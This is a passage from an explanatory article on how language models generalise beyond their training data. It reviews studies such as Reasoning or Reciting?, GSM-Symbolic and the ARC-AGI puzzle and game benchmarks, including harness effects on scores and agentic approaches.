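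Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 tasks while keeping the general method the same. For example, they asked models to add numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The sum 35 + 48 is 83 in base 10 but 84 in base 9, because 5 + 8 makes one nine with four left over, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 is carried.

Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, a guitar with altered tuning, and chess with the starting positions of the knights and bishops swapped. Wu and colleagues called these counterfactual tasks because they depart from the usual assumptions. "35 + 48" has a different correct answer in base 9, which would be concept shift if the model received only the sum. But the instructions specify the base, so the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

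A model might also fail because it ignored or misunderstood the instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore added a simpler question to each task to check whether the model had understood the new rule. For base 9, they asked for the next whole number after a given one, such as 20 after 18. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops started.

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models generally did better than chance on the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. They concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

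A drop in accuracy does not prove that a model lacks the general method. People who understand number bases also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10, because they have memorised sums in base 10. But a person can usually slow down and check each step, whereas the models of 2023 had no special training to do this. Results from o1-preview suggest that such training can close much of the gap, at least on simple tasks with letters and words.

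### School mathematics with different numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions that require the same reasoning as the originals.

The scores of a single model varied considerably between tests. The gap between the best and worst test was more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and around 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance could produce gaps of that size. Suppose a model always gets half of the questions right and has a 60% chance on each of the others. Its average score is 80%, with a standard deviation of

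√(50 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 3.5 points.

The best and worst of 50 tests would then typically be about 16 points apart, even if the new names and numbers made no difference to the model.

Better evidence is that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Contamination could explain this, or the new versions may have been slightly harder, although Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers in similar ranges. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, so even in 2024 it was not a general property of language models. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, and adding conditions to the problems lowered it even more.

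Mirzadeh and colleagues then added irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Such details reduced the accuracy of every model tested, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview. Showing the models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same question did not help several of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data instead of reasoning logically.

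The wrong answer does not show that the models could never reason logically. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a pupil might also assume that the five small kiwis matter. The models had learned a regularity that usually holds in such problems and applied it where it did not hold. This explains the wrong answer and resembles a shortcut. The scores also come from models of 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how often current models make this mistake.

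### Step-by-step reasoning in models trained from scratch

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown training data by training models from scratch to transform strings of letters with two operations. An alphabet shift (A) moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "APPLE" becomes "NCCYR". A position shift (P) moves the first letter to the end, so "APPLE" becomes "PPLEA". In the main tests, the model had to apply two operations in a row and write out the intermediate string before the answer.

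On familiar combinations, the models were 100% accurate. On new ones, they almost never got both the intermediate string and the answer right.

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate string correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA, AP and PA | PP | 100% | 0.01% |
| AP only | PA | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, every training example that began with a position shift continued with an alphabet shift. A model that learned this pattern would get the first step of PP right and the second one wrong. The training examples fit this pattern as well as the intended rule, much as Marcus's even numbers fitted "write 0 at the end". In the second row, the order of the operations does not affect the answer, since both AP and PA turn "APPLE" into "CCYRN". A model that repeated the familiar order would therefore write the wrong intermediate string and still get the answer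 right. Written reasoning can thus look correct when the answer is wrong, or contain an error when the answer is right.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the strings and of the reasoning, and the format of the questions. They concluded that step-by-step reasoning works near the training distribution and becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond it. They supported this view with a bound on the expected error in use:

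R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Here R_train is the average error on n training examples, B is the largest possible error, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds. Δ measures the difference between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have no inputs in common. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the bound is at least B, so it is uninformative. Like Ben-David and colleagues' bound, it gives only a maximum error.

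### Whether small models say anything about large ones

An obvious objection is that a model trained on two operations is unlikely to learn what operations have in common. A large language model has been trained on thousands of procedures, in many orders and with many kinds of content. Lake and Baroni's network learned to use new words through varied training, and Zhao and colleagues' models had nothing comparable.

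Zhao and colleagues partly answered this by training models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch and testing two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They reported that accuracy still depended on the difference between the training and test data, so the effect is probably not limited to tiny networks. But training a larger model on the same few operations does not add variety to its training data, and the two pretrained models were small compared with the leading systems of 2026. The experiments show that step-by-step reasoning does not produce general rules by itself, but they leave open how much more varied training could help.

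Another result supports both sides. When Zhao and colleagues included just 0.015% of the data for an unseen combination in fine-tuning, the models quickly learned it. The new examples may simply have brought the combination into the training distribution. But such rapid learning also suggests that the models already had most of the necessary skill and needed only a few examples to connect the parts.

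### When users ask for different things

Requests to a model also shift in ordinary use, as people find new tasks for it and new groups adopt it. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a collection of one million real requests to OpenAI's models. They sorted the English requests by date, user group and location, and compared them in 192 settings. Requests from different places differed much more than requests from different months. The average score on MAUVE, where a score near 0 means very different, was 0.05 for places and 0.54 for months.

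For each setting, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same pretrained model. They trained the first on requests from an earlier period or a different user group, and the second on data that included the period or group being tested. GPT-4o then judged which copy better answered new requests from that period or group. The first copy lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group had changed.

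The 73% and 88% figures show how often one copy's answers beat the other's, not how far accuracy fell. A model whose answers are slightly worse every time loses every comparison, even if users would hardly notice the difference. Familiarity with the requests may also not be the only cause of the better results. If a few people in one place sent many similar requests, the local copy would have been trained on near duplicates of the test requests. The answers in WildChat also came from several OpenAI models, so the two copies may have been trained on answers from different models. The study does show that the choice of fine-tuning data still mattered despite a shared base of pretraining, at least for models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

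### Signs of unfamiliar input inside a model

A warning that a request is unfamiliar would be useful even if the model could not handle the request. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) looked for such a warning in the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to represent this activity as a combination of a few patterns from a long list. Researchers often call these patterns concepts because many correspond to something a person can recognise.

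Suresh and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 only on children's stories without typing errors, so that text with errors would be clearly unfamiliar to it. They then added one wrong letter to some of the words. The more words they altered, the more concepts became active. When every word contained an error, almost 30% more concepts were active than for clean text.

They combined two warning signs into a single score:

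F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ_i z_i ln((1 − p_i)/p_i).

The first part measures how far the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ is from the model's activity x, relative to a typical error s. In the second part, z_i is the strength of concept i and p_i is how often it was active in training. A concept that was active 1% of the time adds 4.6 for each unit of strength, and one that was active half the time adds nothing. A high score means that the autoencoder reconstructs the activity poorly, uses rare concepts to describe it, or both. The score is similar to Bishop's density check for sensor readings, but it uses the network's internal activity instead of the input.

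Suresh and colleagues also tested larger models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from many subjects.

| Model | Clean questions | Errors in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

GPT-5-thinking-nano was affected least, but it still gave about 55% more wrong answers, even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had noticed the errors. In Llama, the number of active concepts rose as accuracy fell. Suresh and colleagues could not examine the two OpenAI models in this way because their weights are private.

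Typing errors are an imperfect test of how models handle unfamiliar input, because the web text they are trained on is full of such errors. Typing errors can also remove information, for instance by turning one technical term into another, so some wrong answers may have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. The extra concepts appeared together with the wrong answers, but this does not show that they caused them. Still, the score can flag an unusual input before the model starts to answer, which benchmark-wide test scores cannot do.

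### Marcus's case that nothing has changed

In his essay on distribution shift, Marcus argues that language models have the same weakness he described in 1998. They do well near their training examples but can fail absurdly on what he calls outliers. He attributes this to training that adjusts a network's connections locally, and thinks handling outliers requires symbolic rules alongside neural networks. He concludes that without a general solution, human-level AI cannot be near and much of the industry will collapse.

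GPT-4's failure with a shift of 2 fits this description well. However, Marcus's 1998 proof was about a narrower problem, an input feature whose value never changes in training. The letters in a shift-2 cipher are familiar, and so are the words and numbers in the kiwi problem. Both tasks are probably inside the training space as he defined it, and he made no general claim about performance there. The failures on these tasks show that networks can be unreliable with rare combinations, but they are not examples of the failure he proved.

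His claim about outliers is also hard to test. If nobody can measure how far a question is from a secret training set, a critic can explain any success or failure by claiming that the set did or did not contain similar examples. A fair test needs tasks that its designers identify as unfamiliar before they see the results. The makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles have tried to provide such tasks.

Results since 2023 are evidence against a fixed limit on how well language models generalise. GPT-4 was 3% accurate at joining the second letters of words, while o1-preview was 99.9% accurate, although the task had presumably not become much more common on the web. By February 2026 the best models were passing about four-fifths of SWE-bench Verified. Contamination makes that score an unreliable measure of generalisation, but the remaining failures are also unreliable evidence of a limit, because many of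 them came from faulty tests.

Marcus's argument about rules holds up better. He points out that people still use calculators for large multiplications, because a calculator applies the same procedure to every number. Language models that write and run programs do much the same, and he could fairly call this the combination of networks and symbols he has long recommended. His opponents can reply that the network learned when to write a program and what to put in it, which he expected to be the hardest part for networks.

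## ARC-AGI: puzzles meant to be unlike the training data

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that are easy for people but hard for developers to prepare a system for. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, introduced the first set in 2019. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and official scores come from secret puzzles, so a model can't recall the answers from the web. Scores stayed low for years and then rose quickly on every version. Researchers disagree about whether models learned to handle new kinds of puzzle or had trained on enough similar ones.

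### How developers can buy skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His extreme example is a program that stores video game situations with the right action for each and, in a new situation, takes the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a program could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything else. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it.

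A test of generalisation must therefore account for what the developer knew. Chollet used "developer-aware generalisation" to mean the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. New CoinRun levels do not test this, because the developer has the program that generates them and can train on as many as needed. Those levels are in-distribution, and Chollet called success on them local generalisation. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations within one area, such as making coffee in any kitchen, and extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task.

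He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill, the one that needed fewer examples is the more intelligent.

### Working out a rule from a few examples

Chollet's first test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has an average of 3.3 demonstrations, each with an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells. The solver has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. The answer counts only if the output grid has the right size and every cell is correct.

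One puzzle works roughly as follows. In the first demonstration, a red shape is to the left of a blue one, with three empty cells between them, and it moves three cells to the right in the output. In the second, the red shape is above the blue one, with a gap of five cells, and it moves down five. "Move three cells to the right" fits only the first demonstration, but "move towards the blue shape until they touch" fits both. If the red shape in the test input is to the right of the blue one with a gap of two cells, the solver should move it two cells to the left.

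The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, can touch and can be counted. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a network cannot learn the rule in advance. But it could learn how to find such rules from many similar puzzles, much as Lake and Baroni's network learned to use new words. Whether a secret puzzle is out-of-distribution then depends on how closely it resembles the puzzles in the network's training data.

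### Harder puzzles and games without instructions

In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) described several weaknesses of the first set of puzzles. Four competitions had used the same 100 private puzzles and reported about 10,000 scores on them, which could gradually reveal what the puzzles were like. Together, the teams in the 2020 competition had solved 49% of these puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of simple programs.

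ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines more rules in each puzzle. In one puzzle, some coloured rectangles have holes, and the solver gives each of the other shapes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, a colour in the grid determines the side on which the solver stacks the shapes. People took 2.7 minutes per puzzle on average, whereas they had solved many of the older puzzles almost instantly. Every puzzle in the new test sets was solved by at least two people.

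ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but receives no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, tried to keep the games unfamiliar. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They published 25 games as demonstrations and kept 110 secret. They made the secret games harder and deliberately out-of-distribution relative to the public ones.

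A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. Leaving aside a cap for very efficient play, the score for a completed level is

S = (h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person needed and a is the number the model needed. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that completed only the first level of every game, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%.

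### Scores from 2020 to September 2026

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 20% to about 34%. Language models without special methods did much worse. According to Chollet, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5% in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 broke the record in December 2024. Chollet reported that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles.

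The competition scores in the table come from the competitions' private puzzles. ARC Prize measured the other scores on separate secret sets that it uses to test commercial models.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | Competition winner | 53.5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, about $200 per puzzle | 76% |
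| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, about $20,000 per puzzle | 88% |
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, public version | 3.0% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Competition winner | 24% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |

In 2026 the best models also passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which had been almost unsolved a year earlier.

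*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked whether o3's result showed intelligence or only that ARC-AGI-1 was a poor measure of it. The success of simple program search in 2020 somewhat supports the second explanation, but o3 solved many puzzles that program search had not.

### Adapting to a single puzzle

The winning entry in 2020 searched for a program that solved each puzzle. Its developer wrote a library of simple operations, such as flipping a grid or changing a colour, and the computer tried combinations until one reproduced the demonstrations. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 two-step programs and a million three-step ones, so the search soon becomes too large. This method adapts to each new puzzle without training data, but it can find only rules that the library can express.

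Test-time training, which produced the breakthrough in the 2024 competition, instead adapts a network's weights to each puzzle. Typically, the solver treats one demonstration as the test and the others as examples, and repeats this for each demonstration. Rotating or reflecting all the grids in a puzzle gives eight versions of it, so three demonstrations yield 24 training examples, and swapping colours yields many more. After a few steps of gradient descent on these examples, the network predicts the answer to the real test. The solver then restores the original weights for the next puzzle.

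The puzzle's own examples are in effect a tiny sample from the new distribution. The method resembles Pomerleau's retraining of ALVINN for each new road, except that it happens during the test. However, the 2024 winner, which scored 56% on one secret set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored only 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

Most of these networks had also trained on other puzzles beforehand, which makes it hard to tell how much adaptation contributed. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, is a clearer case because it starts from scratch on every puzzle and uses no outside data. ARC Prize reports that it solved about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Some ARC-AGI-1 puzzles can therefore be solved by training only on their own examples. The 4% is weak evidence that this also holds for ARC-AGI-2, since Chollet and colleagues generally did not consider scores below 5% on that benchmark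 meaningful.

### Practising on synthetic puzzles

Developers can also train a model on new puzzles generated by a program or a language model, which extends the training distribution towards the test puzzles. NVARC, the team of NVIDIA researchers that won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%, combined synthetic puzzles with test-time training. Its model had only 4 billion weights and cost about $0.20 per puzzle, so these methods could partly make up for a model's small size.

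Reinforcement learning on reasoning trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, which extends the training distribution to include reasoning steps as well as finished texts. Given a new puzzle, the model can then propose a rule, test it against the demonstrations and try another if the first fails. Its weights stay the same, but its later reasoning depends on the results of these tests. ARC Prize credits this kind of reasoning with the first real progress by language models on ARC-AGI-1.

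These methods can also be combined. A model can generate puzzles, solve them, train on the reasoning behind the solutions that pass a check, and repeat the cycle with millions of puzzles. The training data may then cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that the model needs little or no adaptation to solve a secret one. Solving it would then require only local generalisation, even though nobody has leaked the puzzle.

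### Why 62.7% and 99.9% are different tests

A harness is the software that connects a model to a game. It passes each grid to the model, carries out the model's action and determines what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both.

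| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves from the model's history as the game went on.

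The 99.9% is therefore not comparable with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8%, although many outlets compared them, including TNW by its own admission. With the same type of harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Live Science reported researchers' warnings that Astra's scores depended on heavy prompt optimisation. But preserving reasoning and condensing a history give a model no information about a game's rules, so the higher score is a reasonable measure of how well Astra plays when it can retain its earlier reasoning, as people can.

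With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but the run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The human success rate of "100%" means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that everyone solved every game. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

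Researchers built a harness around three public games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a version of a fourth game, up from 0% without it, but stayed at 0% on a fifth. In Chollet's terms, a harness written for particular games adds the developers' knowledge to the system, and the official scores exclude such harnesses.

### New puzzles or familiar ones

ARC Prize itself believes that dense training on similar puzzles helped leading models on the first two tests, whether or not developers intended it. It cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which the model called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC puzzles use that colour code, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, so the model must have seen ARC material in training. This is not surprising, since the public puzzles had been online since 2019. The example does not show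 how much of the model's score came from that material.

The public version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 but 3% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid. This drop is stronger evidence that the model depends on familiar puzzles, but the new puzzles were also harder for people, so the drop reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. *PotARCin* (2026) raises a further doubt about high scores on ARC-AGI-1, because a model may produce the right grid without having learned a rule it can reuse in closely related puzzles.

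Astra's result is better evidence that a model can handle something new. Training on the 25 public games should help less with secret games that have mostly different mechanics, and even to score 62.7%, Astra had to discover goals that nobody had described. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, called the result "a meaningful step change" in a statement on the launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

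However, ARC Prize had shown the format publicly since July 2025, and a developer could have generated thousands of similar games for training. The foundation had warned against this in its paper, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months could have come from better general reasoning, practice on such games or both. ARC Prize described the result as progress towards generalisation but did not claim that Astra had human-level general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed goals and predictable rules.

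### Agents that can look things up and write programs

A model can also go beyond its training data by getting the information or tools it lacks. In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that adjusting a model's weights is not enough for some inputs, a limit they call the parameter coverage ceiling. No update can supply a fact that is missing from both the old training data and the new input, such as yesterday's news, and exact calculation with very long numbers is better left to a calculator.

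The proposed solution is an agent that judges whether and how an input is unfamiliar, chooses a response, uses outside resources such as a search engine or calculator, and checks the result. It may also ask a person or decline to answer. By this definition, a system that searches the web before every answer is not an agent, because it does not choose whether to search.

In the formal part of the argument, R is the set of inputs that the model can handle by itself, and E is the set that it can handle with outside resources. The agent can therefore handle R ∪ E, which is at least as large as R. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is true by definition, and they only sketch an argument for the ceiling.

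On ARC-AGI-3, for example, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game when ARC Prize let it write and run code. In the maze with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra got the information it needed from the game, and its programs carried out long plans exactly.

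As with multiplication, this works only if the network chooses the right program, and it may choose the wrong one in an unfamiliar situation. In a game, a wrong prediction shows up quickly on the next screen, and the player can usually restart the level. If a system misreads a medical scan, the error may not be discovered until the patient has had the wrong treatment.
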